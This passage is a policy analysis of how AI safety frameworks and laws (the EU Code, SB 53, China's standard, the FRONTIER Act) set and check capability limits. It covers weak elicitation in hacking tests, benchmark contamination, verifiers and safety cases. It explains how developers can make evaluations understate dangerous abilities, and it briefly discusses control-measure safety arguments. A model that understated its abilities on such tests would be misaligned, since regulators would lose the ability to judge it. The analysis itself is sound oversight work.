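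OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to cause a disaster without a person directing it. The timing is harder to defend, because a condition that first appears in the report on the model it exempts looks like an exception made for that model, even if staff had always read the framework that way. Internal records from before the tests would help show whether they had. If the explanation changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version with a justification.

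In OpenAI's favour, it chose the "high" category as a precaution. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, and it released the model with monitoring and restricted access to its advanced abilities. A company trying only to avoid its own rules could have kept the model in a lower category.

The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed.

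A similar argument arose in July 2026 over a model that OpenAI was using internally. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to have met the criteria for "critical", OpenAI's highest cyber category, and asked whether the company disputed this. This was an outsider's reading of the framework, not a test result. Even if everyone agreed on the category, a reviewer might have had little to check, because the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded described security measures in detail for "high" models but not for "critical" ones.

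### Weak elicitation in the hacking example

A developer can also keep its limits and test less thoroughly. In the invented example for the EU Code, the model completed 48 of 100 hacking tasks, which is above the working limit of 45.

Suppose the evaluators gave the model five attempts at each task and counted the task as completed if any attempt succeeded. The model always completes 30 of the tasks and never completes another 46. On each of the remaining 24, an attempt succeeds a quarter of the time. If the attempts are independent, the expected number of completed tasks after k attempts is

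30 + 24 × (1 − 0.75ᵏ)

| Attempts per task | Tasks completed on average | With a 15-point margin (limit 45) | With a 10-point margin (limit 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 3 | 44 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 5 | 48 | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| 10 | 53 | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

The model is the same in every row. The developer can make it acceptable by cutting the attempts from five to three or the margin from 15 points to 10. Neither change requires the developer to lie, and "The model completed 44 of 100 tasks" would be true.

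An attacker who could retry indefinitely would complete 54 tasks. Testing with one attempt misses 18 of them, which is more than the 15-point margin. The evaluators could also weaken the test in other ways, such as giving the model less time or poorer tools.

The realistic number of attempts depends on the scenario. A criminal breaking into a guarded network may get only one chance before someone notices, while a criminal looking for flaws in downloaded software can try thousands of times in private. The developer should therefore choose the number to fit the scenario, before seeing any scores. The EU Code requires evaluators to match the attackers in the scenario, so the AI Office could object to a test that allows only one attempt if a real attacker would get many.

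A reviewer should ask for the model's score at each number of attempts. If the score was still rising quickly when the evaluators stopped, they had probably not found the most the model could do.

Few companies explain this part of their work in their frameworks. Of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded, five scored zero for explaining how their elicitation would match that of real attackers, while OpenAI scored 90 percent. None of the company cases above proves that a developer weakened a test on purpose, but Karnofsky's remark about pressure shows why one might.

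### Late reports and friendly reviewers

A report is less useful if it arrives after people have started using the model. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a short report on a model's tests and limits), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

Google faced a dispute over which model a report covered. On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", and Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

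Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, which would mean that people used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing is suggestive but does not prove this. Which model Deep Think ran on could matter under SB 53, because the report on a new model is due by its release.

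Outside reviewers can catch such problems only if they are asked to look for them. In its scaling policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had tested a model but would have no mandate to say that the tests were too easy.

Outside testers also need a version of the model close to the one released. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack, and that xAI gave outside evaluators "an early version" to test. The evaluators' findings apply to the released model only if xAI changed little before release.

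None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A developer could therefore hire several testers and quote only the most favourable one. Reviewers can also have ties to the companies they assess. SaferAI, which produced the study by Stelling and colleagues, helped G42 write the framework that the study ranked third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42's scores are generous.

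### Warning signs and remedies

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, so a reviewer should treat it as a reason to ask for more evidence.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A limit disappears or rises around the time a model reaches it | The old limit measured the wrong thing | A dated reason for the change, and the model's score against the old limit |
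| "Will" becomes "may", or a number becomes an adjective | The company keeps the precise version confidential | Both versions of the framework, without redactions |
| An exception first appears in the report on the model that needs it | The wording was always unclear | Internal records from before the tests |
| The score is just below the limit | Chance | The number of test runs, all their scores and the reason for the margin |
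| The score was still rising with each extra attempt | A real attacker would get only a few tries | The score after each number of attempts |
| Outside testers saw an early version | Later changes were small | A repeat of the main tests on the released version |
| The report covers the previous model | The update was minor | The test dates and a comparison of the two models |

A public change log with dates and reasons would reveal most rewording. It would have made the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind easier to judge, because readers could have compared the stated reasons with the test results at the time. It wouldn't reveal a limit that was too loose from the start, or a promise that the company puts in a separate voluntary document.

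Raw samples of a model's answers can reveal scoring mistakes. A reviewer might find that the evaluators counted a refusal as a lack of ability, or that half the hacking attempts failed because a tool had crashed. The EU Code requires five samples per evaluation, which is too few to find such mistakes, and even a full set would not show which tests the developer never ran.

Outside testers are the best remedy for weak elicitation, because they can try to get more out of the model than the developer did. They need enough time, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the freedom to publish results the developer dislikes. If they get the model to complete 54 tasks and the developer reported 36, the reviewer learns that the original test was too weak, even if the developer's report was accurate.

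Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer left out of the file, such as an earlier test with a worse score or an instruction to stop after three attempts. But to report a breach, they need a precise promise to compare with what the developer did. An employee who knows that the company made only three attempts can report a breach if it promised five, but if it promised "appropriate" testing, the employee can only disagree that three was enough.

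Better checking of a developer's tests may initially make its results look worse. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases polluters report, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures. If developers test more thoroughly because they know someone will repeat their tests, their reported scores for dangerous abilities could rise even though the models are no more dangerous.

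## Keeping a rule current as testing methods change

AI tests become less useful over time as models reach the top of the scale or the questions and answers end up in training data, so a developer can run an honest, well-checked test and still learn little from it. A law that sets a pass mark and a framework that a developer must follow therefore both need a way to keep the tests useful.

### How quickly tests wear out

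SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix a real bug in open-source software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers checked 1,699 problems from an older set and removed the flawed ones. It became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. The most common fault was an automatic check that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all of them had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash,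 given only a problem's ID, recited details of the description and the official fix, including the line numbers.

A pass mark on this test could have had perverse effects. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that solved all the others would have scored about 84 percent. If a law had required 85 percent, the easiest way to pass would have been to train on the solutions. OpenAI competes with the other two developers, but it reported the issue in its own model too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

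OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A new audit estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, some because their checks were too strict and others because an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation, so a regulator that had adopted SWE-Bench Pro on its advice in February would have needed a third test before the end of the year.

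ARC-AGI-3 lost its usefulness as a test mainly because models improved. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent (*ARC-AGI-3* (2026)). ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July, GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in September and GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November.

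These scores exaggerate the speed of the change because the test set-up also changed. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while in the one adapted to OpenAI's models it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in the adapted one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent came from the standard set-up. The fair comparison is therefore with 62.7 percent, which is still a rise of 55 points in eight weeks.

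Tests of dangerous abilities can stop being useful just as fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. GPT-5.6 had scored 78.5 percent, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

### How a worn-out test affects a limit

If a model was trained on the test questions, the direction of the error depends on what the test measures. In the Chinese output test, a clean answer counts in the model's favour, so a model trained on the questions looks safer than it is. In a hacking test, a solved task counts against the model, so a model trained on the solutions looks more dangerous than it is. The second error is bad for the developer but less worrying for everyone else.

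Broken scoring is more dangerous in a hacking test. If the checks reject correct solutions, as many did in SWE-bench Verified, a capable model can score below the limit.

Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, the test cannot measure any further increase in ability. Suppose a developer defined its highest cyber tier as 90 percent or more on ExploitBench, and its model scored 100 percent. The EU Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so the developer would need a harder test to define a new one.

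### How each rule is updated

| Rule | What needs review or renewal | How often | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer's framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think it inadequate | The developer |
| EU Code | The Code itself | At least every two years | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | The developer's framework | At least once a year | The developer |
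| Chinese standard | The keyword library | At least weekly | The provider |
| Chinese standard | The question banks | At least monthly | The provider |

The two-year review of the Code comes from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary.

Tests can become outdated between yearly reviews. If a developer had reviewed its framework in March 2026 and then waited a year, it would have treated ARC-AGI-3 as far beyond its models for about six months after GPT-6 had nearly solved it. California's law also doesn't require a review to result in better methods, so a developer can review a framework that relies on an outdated benchmark and leave the framework unchanged.

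The EU Code ties updates to events as well as to a schedule. Samwald and colleagues list a material improvement in evaluation methods among the possible reasons for updating a model report, along with evidence that the old tests no longer predict behaviour outside the test. If such a development undermines the developer's case that the risk is acceptable, the developer must repeat the risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate. This is the best updating rule of the three because it addresses the problem directly. Its weakness is that the developer judges whether the change is material and has only to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

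China updates its test questions fastest but its pass marks slowest. The 90 percent pass mark has not changed since 2023, and the February 2024 technical document did not take effect as a national standard until November 2025.

New questions also give less protection if they closely resemble the old ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could beat earlier versions of that test without seeing the secret questions. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. This can be repeated for millions of puzzles if necessary. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a Google model that used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it.

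This kind of training is less of a problem for a content test than for a test of general reasoning. If a provider trains its model on a million varied questions that invite defamation, and the model stops defaming people, the rule has worked. The rule fails only if real users ask in ways that neither the training nor the test covered.

### The argument against fixed limits

Coglianese and Crum think fixed limits are the wrong main strategy for AI, even if they are updated often. They argue that a rule is a generalisation, so it works best when the regulated products are reasonably alike and stable and cause harm in ways people understand. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and developers keep changing them. A harm can come from the hardware, the software, the data, the training or some combination. Regulators also tend to know less about the systems and their harms than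 the companies do.

A fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it was written to prevent. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model could still learn to discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might keep developers from finding and correcting the discrimination. Coglianese and Crum instead want a legal "leash" that requires companies to keep looking for harms and responding to them.

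The argument is strong for general capabilities. Any limit a legislature set on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 would have meant something quite different by September. A legislature also can't write a test for a danger nobody has identified yet, but it can impose a duty to keep looking, which might uncover the danger.

The argument against fixed requirements is weaker for narrow tasks that stay the same. Coglianese and Crum accept this for car brakes, and also suggest that a law could require a chatbot to offer crisis-line information when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. The second example is a serious concession because it involves a general-purpose model. A model's many uses are a good reason not to judge it by one score, but they do not rule out a fixed requirement for one of those uses.

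Changes in the technology also matter less if the desired result stays the same. People will presumably still want a chatbot to offer a crisis line in 2030, whatever model runs it. Testers will have to update their questions as users find new wordings that get around the safeguard, but they may not have to change the requirement. China's standard works roughly this way. Its drawback is that a 90 percent pass mark that was demanding in 2023 may be easy to meet now, which is a reason to review the mark rather than abandon it.

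### Enforcing "state of the art"

The EU Code requires evaluations to at least match the "state of the art", which its glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The glossary defines best practice as what developers of the models the Code covers accept as best at the time. Neither definition names a test, so if experts disagree about where the forefront is, a developer can probably find a respectable expert to defend the cheaper method, and the AI Office has little to enforce.

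The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is one such disagreement. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the benchmark's makers chose a simple, generic set-up to make comparisons fairer, whereas commercial developers adapt the set-up to each model. In reply, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings available to every customer but not set-ups built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

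A generic set-up is better for comparing models, while an adapted one is better for finding out how much a model can do. But if a framework set a limit of 80 percent on a dangerous ability and two set-ups gave 62.7 and 99.9 percent, whether the model was under the limit would depend on which set-up was used.

The Code answers this question more clearly than the phrase "state of the art" suggests, because it requires evaluators to minimise the risk of understating what a model can do and to match the tools and set-up that people are expected to use. An official could therefore insist on the adapted set-up if customers will have it too.

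The developer must also record why it chose a method and show the record to the AI Office on request. The Code's opening principles allow a less advanced method only where it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The AI Office can therefore object to a clearly outdated method without proving which method is best. If a developer relied on SWE-bench Verified alone in December 2026 to show that its model was weak at programming, the Office could point out that the benchmark's publisher had abandoned it.

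Borderline cases will be much harder. *From Code to Compliance*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, says the Code's success will depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. A large developer can assign more people to defend its choice of method than the AI Office has working on AI safety. A pass mark avoids an argument about methods after each test only if the rule fixes the method as well as the number, and that method may have been chosen years earlier.

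### Starting with principles and moving to rules

A legislature could impose broad duties now and specific rules later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. As good methods emerged, the principles would become specific rules.

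They apply this idea to nine safety practices on a list from the UK government. For model evaluations, they recommend leaving the law, regulations and even voluntary standards fairly abstract for now. One reason is that the best way to elicit a model's abilities differs between models, and the developer's staff know most about it. Some requirements can already be specific, such as which categories of information a developer must report.

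The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that a stricter, more rule-based approach might be better if some of them are wrong. Most still look reasonable two years later:

| Assumption in 2024 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Still true; the best models went from 78.5 to 100 percent on a hacking test within months |
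| Many safety practices are at an early stage | Still true of evaluations; OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks in one year |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Weaker; US and British government testers now run their own tests of hacking ability |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true; Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because of competition |
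| Regulators lack expertise and information | Partly true; the AI Office gained the power to demand information in August |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested; there appears to be no public ruling on a developer's framework |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Probably true of companies with over $500 million in revenue |

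The conflict of interest is the most awkward assumption for the proposal. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it can support either approach, because companies with poor incentives may misuse a broad principle or look for loopholes in a detailed rule.

The EU has followed the first half of the plan. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the proposal, later became a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, fixed measures of whether a company was meeting its commitments, and said not to expect them in the final version. The drafters made the reporting duties more precise instead.

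Nothing yet commits the EU to moving from broad duties to rules. The proposal gives conditions for that move but no date, and companies that benefit from broad duties will have little reason to ask for narrower ones. A legislature could set a date for deciding which methods are ready to become rules, or leave the updating to licensed private verifiers.

Coglianese and Crum, writing a year later, expect less from the move to rules. They accept targeted rules but think AI will always need the broader management duty as well. This seems right for dangers nobody has identified yet.

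Rules can also become less prescriptive over time. Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators started with concrete rules and later made them more principle-based. China has done something similar on a small scale by moving its refusal rates from the main text to a reference appendix.

Schuett and colleagues prefer detailed rules where adequate safety measures exist, people outside the companies can improve those measures about as well as the companies can, and legal certainty is an important goal. Tests for defamation or pornography come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but tests for help with biological weapons do not, because there is no agreed way to convert their scores into a level of risk.

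### Comparing scores from different question banks

Renewing the questions makes it harder for a model to pass by memorising them, but it also makes scores harder to compare. A score of 90 percent this month does not mean the same as 90 percent last month if the new questions are easier. Examination boards have the same problem when they set a new paper each year. One solution, known as equating, is to repeat some questions in both papers and use them to adjust the scores.

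In this invented example, a regulator tests model A in October and model B in November. Each test has 1,000 questions, of which 200 appear in both:

| Questions | Model A, October | Model B, November |
|---|---|---|
| 200 shared questions | 88 percent | 82 percent |
| 800 other questions | 91.75 percent | 93.25 percent |
| All 1,000 | 91 percent | 91 percent |

Both models pass with the same score. But model B did 6 points worse on the questions that both models answered. If the gap is the same on the rest of the October questions, model B would have scored

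91 − 6 = 85 percent

on the October test and failed. The November test was therefore about 6 points easier, and a score of 90 percent in October corresponds to about 96 percent in November.

The adjustment is only an estimate. With 200 shared questions, chance could move the figure of 85 percent by about 6 points either way, assuming the two models' mistakes are unrelated. That range just includes the pass mark, so the regulator could not be sure that model B would have failed in October. Sharing 500 questions would cut the margin to about 3 points, but half the test would then consist of old questions.

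Old questions are also the ones a provider is most likely to have trained on. Suppose the provider of model B obtained the 200 shared questions and raised its score on them from 82 to 92 percent. Its total score would rise only from 91 to 93 percent, but the regulator would now find model B 4 points better than model A on the shared questions and estimate its October score at 95 percent. An adjustment meant to correct for an easy test would then turn a likely failure into a comfortable pass. The shared questions therefore have to stay secret, which is impossible under the current Chinese system because providers write their own question banks.

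Equating makes sense for pupils because they would remember the first paper when they sat the second, but an unchanged model would not. A regulator could keep several older models on its own computers and test them on every new question bank in full. If their average score was 3 points higher than on the previous bank, the regulator could raise the pass mark by 3 points without reusing any questions.

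The reference models should come from different developers, since a question that is easy for one model may be hard for another. They would also need replacing from time to time, because once a model scores nearly 100 percent on every bank, its scores no longer show which bank is easier.

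## Drafting a rule that combines process and pass marks

Reference models and secret questions can keep a pass mark meaningful only if a test can measure the harm. A drafter who wants one law to cover both defamation and biological weapons will probably need a different kind of duty for each, so it helps to answer the questions below separately for each harm.

### Five questions for each harm

| Question | Favours a pass mark | Favours a process mandate | Favours an outcome standard |
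|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone see the harm in a single output? | Yes | No, it depends on what people do with the model | No, but a court could recognise it later |
| Is there an agreed test? | Yes | No, and methods are changing fast | No, and there may never be one |
| Would an unacceptable model fail often enough to count? | Yes | No | No |
| Who knows most about the model? | Outside testers know enough | The developer | The developer, but a court can obtain its records |
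| What do a wrong pass and a wrong fail cost? | Both costs are moderate | A wrong pass costs far more | The company could pay for the harm |

A drafter can answer the third question by multiplying the number of test questions by the highest acceptable failure rate. With 1,000 questions and a rate of 10 percent, the product is 100 failures, which is enough to count. With a rate of one in a million, it is 0.001, so nearly every model would get a perfect score, including many that are far too dangerous.

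On the fourth question, the developer usually knows the most about the model but may know less about the harm. Government weapons experts may know which missing step stops most would-be attackers, but may be unable to publish it. This is a reason to let developers choose how to draw out a model's abilities and to have outsiders with security clearance judge what the results mean.

The fifth question involves a small calculation. Let p be the probability, after testing, that a model is unacceptable, A the cost of wrongly passing it and D the cost of wrongly failing an acceptable one. Holding the model back is better if

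p × A > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (A + D)

If a wrong fail costs $2 million in delay and a wrong pass costs $18 million in harm, the regulator should hold the model back when p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 10 percent. If the costs are $100 million and $10 billion, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. Few tests for dangerous abilities can justify 99 percent confidence that a model is safe, so the regulator shouldn't base its decision on a score alone.

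A drafter has reasons to use both a pass mark and a required process for hacking. A tester can see whether a model broke into a computer, and a capable model does so often enough for the tester to count the successes. But hacking tests become outdated within months, and wrongly passing a dangerous model could cause serious damage. The drafter might therefore set a numerical limit but leave the choice of test to a process that someone outside the company reviews.

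### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most developed mixture so far is H.R. 9925, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds duties as developers grow:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
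| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

The first two tiers closely resemble the state laws, including the Illinois audits, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. The Under Secretary could probably require measurable thresholds without a new act of Congress.

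The third tier is the bill's main innovation. An independent verification organisation, or verifier, is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In such a market, the government sets the goal and licensed private regulators compete on how to reach it.

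To get a licence, a verifier proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. The verifier then goes through the same steps at least every six months:

1. It reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about them.
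3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the main findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the verifier concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has shown a new ability, it has seven days to say so. The EU Code also ties updates to events, but it lets the developer decide whether an event matters, whereas the bill gives that decision to the outside verifier.

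### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The verifier applies an outcome standard by judging whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, a model meets this standard if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

The test could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the expected cost as long as the chance of catastrophe is below $20 billion / $1 trillion, or 2 percent. If ten models each carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

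The definition also doesn't specify who has to receive the benefits. A verifier could count gains to customers and shareholders against a risk that falls on everyone else. Two competent verifiers could disagree by a factor of ten about either the benefits or the risk, so the Under Secretary would at least need to settle how to value benefits and lives.

### The consequences of a bad assessment

A very large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day if it doesn't hire a verifier, refuses access, misses a report or misrepresents the facts in its response. The bill sets no penalty for failing the benefit test or rejecting the verifier's corrections. It directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the penalty clause doesn't mention breaches of those rules.

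The developer also doesn't need the verifier's approval to release a model. If it released a model a week after an assessment, the next assessment could be almost six months away, unless the verifier reported early or the Under Secretary ordered an extra one.

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects to this. ARI's president, Brad Carson, argues that the bill leaves the cost-benefit decision on release to companies with a strong incentive to release. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

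The government could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Breaking either would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. If the Secretary has published test methods relevant to the finding, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. A government test could therefore have legal weight, though the bill sets no pass mark for it.

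### What keeps a verifier strict

The bill's outcome standard is stricter for verifiers than for developers. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to fail the benefit test, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. A verifier also loses its licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. A verifier that measured hacking only with ExploitBench would have needed a new test once GPT-6 scored 100 percent.

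These are good rules, but they depend on someone noticing the failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could work for years without one. Developers choose their verifiers, and while King expects competition to reward competence and speed, it could also reward leniency. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence".

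The best safeguard may be a less prominent clause that lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier one. A regulator could regularly have two verifiers assess the same developer without seeing each other's results, then investigate any large differences.

This would take money and staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in one line of the definitions and gives the office no budget or special hiring powers. The office would have 180 days to write the main rules. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, gave similar work to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year for it.

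### Support, objections and status

Many specialists like the bill. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but saw flaws. Supporters mainly argue that verifiers can change their methods without waiting for Congress.

The most serious objection concerns state law. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers covering transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. King takes this to mean new state laws, but the word "enforce" could also cover existing ones. ARI warns that the ban would apply immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop.

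If the existing state laws lapsed, large developers would have no legal duty to publish a framework until a year after the bill became law. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first suitable one was licensed, but the bill sets no deadline for that licence. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomes the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which seems an easy fix.

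The federal bill would not fully replace some protections in California's law. Its ban on false statements covers only knowing falsehoods in the report on a new model. ARI also criticises the bill for not giving whistleblowers a route to report. Anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but an employee who knew only that the company had skipped a promised test would have no incident to report. The bill also does not protect against retaliation.

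King identifies two gaps in coverage. A company with little revenue could spend more than $10 billion on AI without counting as "very large." The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation. King suggests also covering models that score high enough on designated benchmarks. An outdated benchmark would do less harm in that role than as a pass mark, because the result would be regulating too many developers rather than approving a dangerous model.

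The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan (2026), *US HB9925*). Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and, after the Hugging Face incident, for new language on containing models (Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). H.R. 9925 does not appear to have become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

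### Risk limits set by government

A government could set the maximum risk itself instead of having verifiers weigh benefits against risks. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds because risk estimates are unreliable. They also argue that regulators should ultimately define acceptable risk.

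Suppose a government limits each model's chance of causing an attack that kills more than 50 people to one in 10,000 a year. If 20 groups a year try to use the model for such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 200,000. If 200 groups try, the allowance falls to one in 2 million. No study of human volunteers could measure an effect that small, so experts would have to judge which abilities are compatible with the limit.

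A common limit would still be useful. It would not rise with a model's expected profits, and a company couldn't loosen it to match a competitor. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU declared their intention to define thresholds for severe AI risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are limited. None of the laws described so far sets a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

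### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the invented hacking example, the main claim might be that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim would depend on three narrower ones: attackers can't complete more than 45 tasks through the filter, can't remove the filter, and can't steal the model. Each claim would have its own evidence, so a reviewer could see what would follow if one claim failed.

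*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures can stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Only the first resembles an ordinary capability test, so safety cases are more useful than pass marks once models can do dangerous things.

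OpenAI adopted safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI can change these requirements because they are its own policy.

A long argument can look stronger than it is. If a conclusion depends on four independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. For that chance to reach 99 percent, each claim would have to be about 99.7 percent likely.

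The people who write a safety case may also assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A law that requires safety cases should therefore also require someone independent to write the best case against release.

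### A clause for harmful content

This draft clause is for harms that people can recognise in a single answer, such as defamation or discrimination:

1. The regulator appoints a testing body that has no financial interest in any provider.
2. The testing body writes at least 100 questions on each listed risk and keeps them secret. It runs the model on computers it controls.
3. The provider registers the model's digital fingerprint before the test and gets one attempt. It may register a new version only after a material change to the model, and the testing body publishes every result.
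4. The model passes if at least 90 percent of all its answers, and at least 80 percent of its answers on each risk, contain none of the listed risks.
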